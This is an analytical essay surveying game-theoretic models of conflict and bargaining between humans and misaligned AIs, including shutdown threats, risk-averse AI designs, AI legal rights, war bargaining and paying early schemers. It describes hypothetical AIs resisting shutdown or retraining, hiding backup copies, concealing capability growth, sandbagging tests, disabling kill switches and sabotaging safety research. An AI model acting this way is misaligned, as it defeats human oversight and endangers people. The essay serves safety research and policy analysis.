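Saklakov's AI loses everything when humans shut it down, but other AIs might lose much less, and we can't infer how much from their intelligence. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant AI might care intensely about its own survival or not at all.

The most obvious difference from humans is that an AI can be copied. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can run many instances of it at once. Stopping one instance leaves the file and the other instances untouched. Suppose an AI cares about what all its copies achieve and has hidden a backup. If the backup has an even chance of surviving a failed attack and returning to a peaceful life worth 40, defeat is worth 20 to the AI, which gives the break-even chance of 25% in the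 earlier table. If the backup is certain to survive, defeat is worth as much as peace and the break-even chance is zero. In practice, people would probably hunt for copies after an attack and distrust any they found, so a survivor's prospects would be worse than these examples assume.

Backups that humans control can have the opposite effect. A developer could store the weights of every retired AI that had behaved well, possibly to run again later, and delete the weights of any that attacked. This would reduce what an AI loses by accepting retirement without reducing what it loses if it attacks and is defeated.

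A threat's effect also depends on its target. An instance that cares only about itself has no reason to fear that humans will delete its weights after it finishes running. One that cares equally about every copy will hardly mind being stopped, but it has a lot to lose if humans delete the weights. Anyone making a threat would have to know which kind of AI they face, or threaten both the instance and the weights.

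Some AIs have goals that another system could achieve. An AI that wants a disease cured loses little by being destroyed if a rival laboratory is close to a cure. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which two AIs have the same goals and the weaker destroys itself so that the stronger can pursue them. An AI like this might attack even with a very low chance of success, as long as failure did not endanger its more capable ally. It would have more to fear if people responded to an attack by shutting down every system with similar goals.

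An AI that cares only about a short task has little reason to seize power, but it may still do harm as a shortcut. Suppose that an AI will stop running in an hour and cares only about finishing its task. Honest work gives it an 80% chance of finishing, and breaking into someone else's computer raises that to 90%. A response could affect its choice only if it came within the hour, so the threat of later shutdown gives it no reason to choose honest work.

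The threat of shutdown cannot deter an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, like the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained. But such an AI may still care about what happens while it is running. For example, an agent that collects coins and does not mind how long the game lasts still has a reason to avoid a penalty that takes away coins during the game.

### What else people could threaten

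Where shutdown is a weak threat, people would have to threaten the AI's goals, which they could do by threatening to retrain it to pursue something else. An AI that wants paperclips might find this worse than deletion if the retrained version would recycle them. Developers retrain AIs all the time, so the threat is easy to believe. But for the same reason, an AI may expect to be retrained even if it behaves well, and that would make peace less valuable to the AI, as a background risk of shutdown does.

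People could also threaten to undo what the AI has achieved. If it had made paperclips, people would lose little by melting them down. They would be much less likely to destroy a stock of medicine, so an AI whose goals partly overlapped with human ones might reasonably doubt that they would do it. Threatening to make an AI suffer could work only if it is able to suffer, and the threat would then be cruel.

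Threatening to take away something that people have given the AI looks more promising. If a developer pays an AI and lets it spend the money on its goals, the AI would risk losing all future payments by rebelling. This could work even on an AI that is about to be replaced, because money already set aside could still be spent on its goals after it stopped running. But an AI that always wants more might not settle for any sum that people could afford.

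### AIs that dislike risk

A risk-averse AI might accept fewer resources in exchange for not fighting. The calculations so far assume that an AI values a 50% chance of 100 units of resources exactly as much as 50 units for certain. Most people would rather have the certain 50, because each extra unit is worth less to them than the last.

Suppose that an AI's utility is the square root of the resources it controls. Victory still brings 100 units, peace 40 and defeat none, but their utilities are now 10, about 6.3 and 0. The chance of victory at which the AI breaks even by fighting rises from 40% to about 63%, because peace now gives it almost two-thirds of the utility of victory. The punishment and the AI's strength are unchanged.

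Disliking risk gives an AI a special reason to prefer peace only if peace is less of a gamble than war. Suppose instead that keeping the peace gives the AI a 40% chance of 100 units and a 60% chance of nothing, because humans may shut it down anyway. On average it still gets 40 units. The square-root AI values this gamble at 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the break-even chance is back to 40%.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case for building such AIs in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). The paper starts with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, is indifferent to risk and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. Besides leaving people with less than half, this could put the AI in a position to seize the rest. The AI would also have little reason to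 believe the offer.

Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to value wealth of w dollars at roughly

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. With α = 0.01, the first $100 takes the AI 63% of the way to the greatest utility it could ever have, and $500 takes it more than 99% of the way. Owning the universe is worth barely more to it than owning $1,000.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Rebelling is worth 0.5 and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better once x is a little over $393 (Forethought gives $394). If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is equivalent to being paid about 10 cents a day.

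The required sum falls quickly as the AI's trust rises, to about $81 at 90% confidence in payment. But a deal can work only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Otherwise no sum is enough, because even an infinite one would be worth no more than the chance of being paid. Forethought accepts that this condition may fail for extremely powerful AIs, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, including the same AIs at an earlier stage of training.

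Developers would not need to hit α = 0.01 exactly. An AI with an α ten thousand times smaller would treat everyday gambles almost as a risk-neutral one does. For example, it would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. At the same odds of rebellion and payment as before, its cooperation would cost about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the work of a very capable AI.

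Making an AI too risk-averse could also lead it to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Risk aversion discourages gambles, but a small theft that nobody is likely to notice carries little risk. The proposal is therefore better suited to preventing attempted takeovers than petty crime.

### Objections to risk-averse AIs

AIs might spend their wages on a rebellion. Forethought replies that 10 cents a day adds little to the power of systems that may already be running companies and advising governments. It compares paying them to a dictator giving expensive wine to generals who already command troops. The wine makes the generals less inclined to turn those troops against him. The comparison is weaker for the AI that costs $1,000 a day, especially if thousands of instances can pool their pay. Forethought recommends paying every instance separately,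 in case each cares only about its own money, so the total could become large.

If a developer can buy an AI's loyalty cheaply, a criminal or a hostile AI could buy it too, for example by offering 20 cents. Forethought expects a risk-averse AI to trust its developer's offer more, because a stranger's offer could be a test or might never be honoured. That seems reasonable if the developer has a long record of paying, but a new developer wouldn't have that advantage.

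Training an AI to be risk-averse might give it other traits too. Researchers who trained AIs to write insecure code found that the AIs also became deceptive and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Forethought acknowledges that training an AI to be cautious with money could similarly make it timid or unambitious, and recommends testing this experimentally.

It is harder to test whether this caution would extend to a gamble on world domination. Developers can offer an AI a real choice between $40 and a 50% chance of $100, but not between a salary and a chance to take over the world. An AI could learn to be careful with ordinary sums and still gamble when world domination was at stake. Forethought conjectures that training with real resources would shape the AI's underlying goals, because an AI that cared only about maximising paperclips, and understood what money could buy, would have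 no reason to turn down a favourable bet. However, such an AI would have a reason during training if it knew that its developers rewarded turning down bets. It could then play safe with small sums until it had a chance at something much larger.

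## Humans and AIs that each gain by striking first

Saklakov's model treats the chance of shutdown as a fixed number. But people decide whether to shut an AI down partly by guessing what it would otherwise do to them, and the AI has to guess what they will decide. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a two-player game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*). They conclude that threats of punishment will not prevent conflict, but that giving AIs some of the legal rights of corporations might.

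### AIs strong enough to fight but not sure to win

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, no matter how much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity, so it may neither fear people nor need them. Salib and Goldstein focus on moderate-power AIs because they think this is the only level where law could make much difference. These AIs are roughly as capable as humans, though some may be considerably more or less so, and they might win or lose a fight with humans.

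People have a motive to attack such an AI even if it has done nothing wrong. The company that owns it would rather have an AI whose goals overlap 80% with its own than one whose goals overlap 40%, so it will want to replace or retrain the worse one. The company gets the benefit of doing this, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Courts and police would side with the owner, so an AI that harmed a single executive to avoid shutdown would face the whole government. If it resists at all, its best option is to try to disempower everyone. "Attack" in this model therefore always means a bid for permanent victory, which for humans covers shutting the AI down, retraining it and gaining total control of it.

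### Why each side attacks

The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

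Only the order of the payoffs matters, and two comparisons give each side its incentive to attack. Ranking 5,000 above 3,000 assumes that a successful surprise attack captures more than it destroys. Ranking 1,000 above 0 assumes that attack beats defence, so a side facing an attack does better if it has launched its own. Salib and Goldstein also assume that a war in which both sides attack wastes the most.

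Other assumptions would give a different game. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that it was worth only 2,500 to the attacker, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. If a side that held back could defend itself well enough to keep 1,500, it would do better to hold back even when the other side attacked. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. That makes it a demanding test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs will be in one. In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Salib agreed with his interviewer, Filan, that the dilemma disappears if one side is strong enough to win at little risk.

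### Why legal penalties add nothing

Salib and Goldstein argue that outlawing attacks by AIs and punishing those that attack would not further deter a misaligned AI, because its owner already means to switch it off or retrain it, even if it has done nothing. Similarly, if theft is punished by hanging, a thief has no further penalty to fear for killing the witness.

The table leads to the same conclusion. If the AI attacks peaceful humans, it wins, and no court remains to punish it. If both sides attack, humans are already trying to destroy it. A fine could matter only if humans survived the AI's attack and were not already trying to destroy it, and the model contains no such outcome.

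This argument is convincing for an AI that expects humans to shut it down soon whatever it does, but overstated for one that expects to keep running for years. Even at a 1% risk of shutdown per step, Saklakov's AI still had about half the value of a safe peace to lose. Salib and Goldstein also count both shutdown and retraining as attacks, but an AI might fear one much more than the other, which would leave some room for a further penalty. If an AI really does have nothing to lose, the sensible remedy is to give it something it values and could lose by attacking.

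### A right not to be shut down

One candidate is a right for the AI not to be deleted or given new goals without its consent. Owners could still make the AI work for them all day, so humans would choose between exploiting it and leaving it alone, and the AI would choose between attacking and obeying.

Suppose the right transfers 1,500 units to an obedient AI that humans exploit. The AI gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. An exploited AI now does better to obey, because a war would bring it only 1,000. Humans do better to exploit it than to leave it alone, because 3,500 is more than 3,000. The outcome is peaceful, but the peace depends on humans exploiting the AI. If they left it alone instead, it would do better to attack them, because it would get 5,000 rather than 3,000.

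The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, because war is a little more destructive. The right still has to transfer more than 1,000 units, or the AI will fight. But that leaves humans with less than 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone and get 3,000. The AI would then do better to attack. No transfer can both keep the AI from fighting and leave humans with more than 3,000 unless a surprise attack is worth more than 4,000. Nobody could estimate the real payoffs precisely enough to rely on the arrangement.

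The AI would also have little reason to trust that humans would uphold the right. Everything the AI gains from it comes at humans' expense, so a more generous right gives humans a stronger reason to revoke it. If the AI expects them to revoke it eventually, it faces the original game again, in which it does better to attack.

### Trade instead of threats

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. The right to make contracts matters most. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 from an honest exchange. Either could get 5 by cheating an honest partner, so neither will risk trading. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word.

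A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave nobody able to sue. But humans and AIs could make ordinary deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on a company's computers, which it would use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people could not extort its earnings by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein compare such extortion to that in Portugal, where inquisitors singled out the richest Jewish merchants to extort their wealth, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there.

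Filan asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without courts. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in ordinary commerce, but thought it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Under current law, a developer that emptied its AI's account would only be taking its own money.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both will prefer to keep trading.

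This conclusion depends on a strange assumption in the model, that an attacker loses everything it has earned by trading. An AI that trades 1,666 times and then attacks ends up with 5,000, rather than 5,000 plus the 4,998 it had earned. It is hard to see why it would lose those earnings. If the AI wanted to find prime numbers, for example, it would still have the ones it had found. If attackers keep their earnings, past trade gives them no reason to hold back, so only future trade matters. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, trade brings 4 per round and a surprise attack brings 10. After two rounds of trade, each side has 8. If an attacker kept that 8, it would finish with 18 by attacking in the last round, compared with 12 by trading.

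The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but even infinitely many trades may not be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must be worth less than 0.06% less than the one before. With one trade a day, an AI would therefore still gain more by attacking if it discounts the future by more than about 20% a year, or if it sees more than about a 20% chance each year that humans will end the arrangement. More frequent trade would raise these limits, and the article envisages billions of agreements. Roughly, an AI that discounts the future by 20% a year needs yearly gains from trade of about 20% of what it could seize for trading to be worth as much as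 attacking.

### How much trust peace would need

Even if trade is valuable enough that neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of 0. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, this means there are two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. This situation is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who will each go after a hare instead if they doubt the others.

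Let V be the value to each side of lasting peace, and q the chance, as one side sees it, that the other will keep the peace. Keeping the peace is worth qV. Attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Keeping the peace is therefore better if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

The table gives the trust needed for different amounts of trade, using the article's 3 units per trade and no discounting.

| Trades expected | Value of peace | Trust needed |
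|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein are optimistic partly because they think trade is "risk dominant", which here means the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. This is true only if peace is worth more than 6,000, and they establish only that it can exceed 5,000. In the appendix, peace is worth 12, a surprise attack 10, mutual attack 2 and being the victim 0. If q is the probability that the other side keeps the peace, keeping the peace is better when 12q > 10q + 2(1 − q), which means q must be above 50%. At even odds the two choices are tied, so trade is not risk dominant, although they say in the appendix that it is. The error doesn't undermine the case for trade, since enough trade lowers the required q to almost zero. But if trade were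 only slightly better than war, each side would need to be nearly certain that the other would keep the peace.

To build trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights while the AIs are still weak. People could make a weak AI work for nothing, so dealing with it fairly would be evidence that they meant to cooperate. One objection is that rights would be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override them if AIs tried to seize power and failed. That seems likely, but it makes the rights less reassuring, because an AI that had honoured every contract could lose its rights after a different AI attacked.

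### One player or many

The model cannot represent that unlucky AI, because it treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AIs. Millions of copies of the first human-level AI would act as one if they had the same goals and could coordinate, and the first such AI might attract investment that would otherwise have gone to building others.

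If there are many AIs, people need to trust all of them. With ten independent AIs, each 95% likely to keep the peace, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. With twenty, it is about 36%. But one AI attacking alone is less likely to win, and the others might help stop it.

Treating humanity as one player also hides differences between people's interests. Even if peace is best for people overall, a company may gain by deleting an AI because it bears only a small part of the risk. The AI's rights would have to bind that company. Salib and Goldstein give this as a reason to change the law rather than wait for people to recognise the benefits of trade, since judges and police mostly enforce existing law.

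### Whether AIs would need human workers

Trade can restrain an AI only while people have something to sell. They could sell resources at first, but once those are sold, they would have only their labour. Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably become better than people at every task AIs value, but that trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less to do it than AIs would.

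A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour would give up $500 in fees by doing it. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes a full hour. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it can use its computing power to find more primes rather than to control a maintenance robot.

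Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself, so it would not be short of time. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it would be short of chips or energy instead. A chip shortage would be better for humans, because people can live without advanced chips. They concede that if energy is scarce, the AI does better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They add that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

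Even if the AI is short of chips, comparative advantage shows only that it gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them. It might gain still more by getting rid of them. Suppose a worker saves the AI chip time worth $100 a day for a wage of $20, a gain of $80. If the AI could make $200 a day by using the worker's land and electricity for a data centre, it would do better without the worker. The lawyer does not make this calculation about her accountant, partly because she couldn't seize his office and get away with it.

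Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less conflict between them today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AIs, which could replace human workers with copies of themselves.

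### Rights that make AIs stronger

AIs with rights could spend their earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to an AI too weak to threaten anyone, or to one strong enough to win regardless. They argue that an AI of moderate power would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so granting rights could at worst delay a war. They accept that the delay could be disastrous if the AI used it to become unbeatable, because people might have won an earlier war.

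This problem is more serious if war would be less likely without rights. Suppose people have a 40% chance of winning a war now. If they grant the AI rights, peace lasts unless the AI becomes unbeatable, in which case people lose. If war is otherwise certain, granting rights is better as long as the chance of the AI becoming unbeatable is below 60%. But if war without rights is only 50% likely, people already have a 70% chance of avoiding defeat (50% from peace and 20% from victory), so the limit falls to 30%. The reply therefore relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. If Shulman is right that an AI unsure of winning may hold back anyway, granting it rights is a bigger gamble.

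To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons, or improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They might also have to log their use of computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

Deterrence becomes possible again at this point, because an AI with income and property has something to lose. Courts could scale penalties to the seriousness of the offence. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI become ungovernable, since the offence might not have caused any harm yet. Such penalties should work reasonably well on an AI that is far from becoming ungovernable. An AI only one illegal step away could ignore them, because nobody could collect the fine once it took that step.

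### Retaliating after a first strike

Trade makes peace more valuable, but it doesn't help a side that holds back and is attacked. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers tried to solve this problem with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines provide this ability because an enemy cannot reliably find and destroy them all at once.

Suppose that humans and the AI both have this ability, so that any attack leads to a mutual war worth 1,000 to each. Attacking then brings a side 1,000 whatever the other side does. Holding back also brings 1,000 if the other side attacks, but it brings 3,000 if the other side holds back too, so neither side needs to trust the other to find peace worthwhile.

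Salib and Goldstein suggest some measures of this kind. One is a "kill switch", a global system for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. It could deter an attack even if it often failed. If a surprise attack brings the AI 5,000 when the switch fails and nothing when it works, a switch that works more than 40% of the time makes attacking worth less than the 3,000 from peace. Another measure is modelled on Dead Hand, a Soviet system that could launch nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. The version for AI would cripple production of the most advanced chips, which might harm AIs a great deal and people much less.

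People could use a kill switch to strike first as well as to retaliate, so the better it works, the more reason even a peaceful AI has to disable it. Crippling chip production is less threatening because the AI could keep running on the chips it already had, so it may also be a weaker deterrent.

A related proposal is to keep AIs dependent on people for their survival, which would create something like the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. People would keep control of chip production and critical infrastructure, and build data centres that need human staff. An AI that wiped out humanity would then eventually stop working, without anyone having to detect the attack or decide to retaliate. The proposal would fail once robots could replace the staff. It would also protect people only from extermination, since an AI that needs workers could conquer people and keep some of them working.

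The Cold War is only partly reassuring, because false alarms brought the superpowers close to nuclear war several times. The superpowers could also count many of each other's missiles, whereas people might not know how many copies of itself an AI had hidden. And deterrence would stop people from striking first only if the AI could devastate humanity in return. Few people would want to give an AI that ability, but without it the AI would still have reason to fear a first strike.

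## Bargains between humans and AIs when power is shifting

Humans and an AI that both feared a war could try to negotiate. War would destroy things they could have divided between them, so it is not obvious why two sides that calculate well would ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that if both sides know fighting is destructive, they should be able to agree beforehand on something close to the result they expect from the war, and avoid the losses. Many political scientists had explained wars by saying that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost, which Fearon said leaves out the other side.

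### Why both sides should prefer to settle

Suppose humans and an AI are disputing resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.3, the winner would take everything, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, and humans can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is therefore better than war for both sides.

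The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would be just as wide, running from 0.7 to 0.9. In this model, an AI's strength determines how much humans must concede to it but does not by itself cause a war.

Fearon thought that only two things could convincingly explain why rational parties fight anyway. Each side may know something about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have reason to lie about it, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which is a commitment problem. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, but found this explanation less persuasive because the parties can usually compensate each other or take turns. Humans could similarly compromise over whether an AI keeps running,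 which looks indivisible, by offering to run it half the time or to store it and restart it later.

### When the AI is growing stronger

Now suppose that resources worth 1 arrive every round. The winner of a war receives them from then on, but the damage leaves each side 0.1 worse off every round. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this round and will be 0.8 from the next round on.

From the next round on, the AI could get 0.7 a round by fighting, so it will accept no less, and humans can expect at most 0.3. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.6 a round. To make up the difference, the AI can at most give them everything in the current round, which is worth 1. That is enough if there are only two rounds, because humans can then expect up to 1.3 from peace and 1.2 from war. With three rounds, they can expect at most 1.6 from peace but 1.8 from war, and with ten, at most 3.7 from peace but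 6 from war.

Humans and the AI would both do better with a permanent split of 0.65 for humans and 0.35 for the AI than with an immediate war. But once the AI was stronger, it could get at least 0.7, so it would have reason to reopen the deal, and it cannot commit now to keeping the original split. Humans therefore have reason to attack while they are still likely to win, even if the AI has done nothing wrong. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to strike before they do if striking first helps. If it doesn't help, the AI has reason to hide how fast it is improving until it is safe from attack.

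Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, prove a general version of this result. When one side expects to become stronger and both are patient enough, no sequence of short-term deals can keep the peace permanently, however they negotiate. This holds even if neither side is mistaken about anything or would gain by surprise. Powell (2006) traced the commitment problems described by Fearon to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power.

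How fast power must shift depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Suppose each round lasts a month and both sides value each month 1% less than the one before. The whole future is then worth 100 months of resources, and fighting now is worth 60 months of resources to humans. The table shows the most humans could get from peace if the AI's chance of winning rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 and the AI conceded everything until the rise was over.

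| Time the AI takes to go from 0.3 to 0.8 | Most that humans can get from peace | Value to humans of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31 | 60 |
| 1 year | 38 | 60 |
| 3 years | 51 | 60 |
| 5 years | 62 | 60 |

With these invented numbers, a settlement that neither side would want to break is just possible if the rise takes five years, but not if it takes three.

### Concessions that make the AI stronger

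A concession can itself shift power. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them a reason to return. Suppose that an AI controls 10% of all resources, that its chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, and that each side again loses 0.1 if they fight. The AI would win 54% of the time, so it can expect 0.44 from war, far more than the 0.1 it has. Humans could offer it more, but each transfer would also raise its chance of winning, so it would accept peace only if it held at least two-thirds of all resources. Humans would rather fight at once, since they can expect 0.36 from war now and would keep at most 0.33 after giving up that much.

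Humans can escape the trap by handing over resources in stages, provided that the AI stays peaceful for one round after each transfer or needs that long to turn what it receives into power. If both sides are patient, the AI in the example ends up with about 83% of the resources, though humans still do better at every stage than they would by fighting. The plan fails if any single concession causes a sudden jump in the AI's power, as the first data centre that humans could not switch off might.

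### Goldstein's reasons to expect war

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to the kind of AI that he and Salib considered, which is about as powerful as humans and has conflicting goals. The model assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, so it does not fit AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, which would lose as little as people do when they step on anthills. He uses "war" to mean any large, sustained violent conflict. AIs would not need a government to fight one, since they might rebel inside existing countries as an ethnic minority might.

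He thinks AI power is likely to shift quickly. Models have improved predictably with more training data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to build better AIs. His precedents include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from getting a weapon that would have changed the balance of power between them. He also argues that humans and AIs would quarrel over the things that shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make it weaker, so any compromise would change the balance.

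Humans could stop building the AIs they might come to fear, whereas Sparta could stop Athens from growing only by force. But a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. The AI that negotiates today is also unlikely to be the one that becomes dangerous, because its developer will have replaced it by then. It cannot make promises for its successors, and it may have as much reason to fear them as humans do.

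### Disagreement about who would win

Shifting power would be a problem even if both sides knew exactly how strong they were, and Goldstein doubts that they would. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war, while humans put its chance at 20%. If war would do each side damage worth 10% of what they are bargaining over, the AI will want at least 40% and humans will offer at most 30%. In this model, war becomes likely when both sides are optimistic and their estimates of the AI's chance differ by more than the combined damage.

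The outcome of a war between humans and AIs would be hard to predict. No such war has ever been fought, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Biological weapons would not harm an AI directly, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, too fast for people to follow. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone need not make the two sides disagree about their chances, since both could be equally unsure. But AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, and many people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools that could never rebel.

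If the two sides tried to clear this up by talking, neither could simply believe the other, because, as Fearon pointed out, each gains by misrepresenting its strength. An AI would also have trouble proving its strength. If it could win because it knew of a flaw in the software that runs the power grid, it could prove this only by revealing the flaw, and humans would then repair it.

Baliga and Sjöström report that when each side has private information about its military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side must get a larger share to be satisfied, but a weak side would then pretend to be strong. Claims of strength are therefore believable only if making them carries some risk of war. If both sides know the balance of power and each is unsure only how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will prefer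 it to war.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein still worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to contain. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

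Schelling thought that enemies build this trust around focal points, which are limits that stand out to both sides without negotiation, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits usually hold because each side can answer a violation in kind, for example by bombing the other's cities if its own are bombed. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for their own safety. Attacks on the AI could also kill people, because many data centres are in or near cities.

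This argument is less certain than the one about power. Humans and AIs might find limits that Schelling never considered, such as leaving hospital computers alone or not destroying stored copies, but they would have to find them during a war, with no precedents.

### Which of the remedies are feasible

The easiest remedy Goldstein proposes is better measurement of each side's power. Developers and outside evaluators already test AIs for dangerous abilities, and governments could run war games at modest cost. An AI may deliberately do badly on such tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Measurement should still help, because peace is much easier to arrange when both sides know the balance of power.

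Goldstein also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AIs to improve AIs. In the example above, these limits would do more than anything else to make a settlement possible. Enforcing a cap looks technically feasible as long as the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, but rival companies and governments would have to accept it and check on each other.

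Goldstein suggests supplying focal points by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this, and the territory would give the AI a base that humans could not easily switch off, which is the kind of power shift he warns about. He also revives physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that governments publish lists of what they would destroy in return for each attack. The list might match each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if an AI attacked that city. This would be simple to announce, but an AI with copies elsewhere might consider the cluster a small loss.

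He also hopes that AIs with democratic institutions would stay at peace with human democracies, because democracies have almost never fought each other. But that record comes from democracies whose voters could not be copied. If AIs could vote, whoever ran the most copies might win every election. A more practical approach is to build AIs with different designs, so that they find it hard to act together. Competing developers already do this to some extent.

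### Paying an early AI to help

If a misaligned AI expects to lose a fight now and to be replaced soon, humans may be able to offer it a better outcome than either. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal by researchers at Redwood Research who study how to control untrusted AIs, describes how this might work. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own.

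Their story begins in March 2028 with an AI that does nearly all of a company's programming. It would like to take over but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. It never rebels, and nobody finds out what it wanted. Nine months later the company releases a more capable successor, which does take over. The early AI could have warned people, but nobody had given it a reason to.

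Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees must look after the AI's interests. The AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, and reveal any security flaws or secret signals between AIs it knew about. It could then direct the money to any harmless purpose. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

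Redwood Research considers AIs with at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such an AI could help its successor take over instead, but the successor may not share its goals and cannot promise it anything in advance. Redwood Research compares such an AI to someone in a besieged city who thinks of opening the gates in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

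Both sides could gain from a bargain, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that the AI can expect 1% of the future's resources by working against humans, and that its help would cut the chance of a later takeover from 50% to 30%. Humans promise it 3% if they stay in control. Even if the AI thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep the promise, it expects 0.7 × 0.5 × 3%, or 1.05%, from accepting. Humans expect 0.7 × 97%, or about 68%, compared with at most 50% otherwise.

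A later essay, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, expresses less confidence that the gains would be this large. If AIs improve very quickly, they may go almost directly from being controllable without a deal to wanting more than developers could reasonably offer. Humans may not want to give influence to an AI with abhorrent goals, even to weaken a later one. And if an AI wants something humans could very easily give, it may be wrong to make the AI earn it.

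### A simple model of a deal

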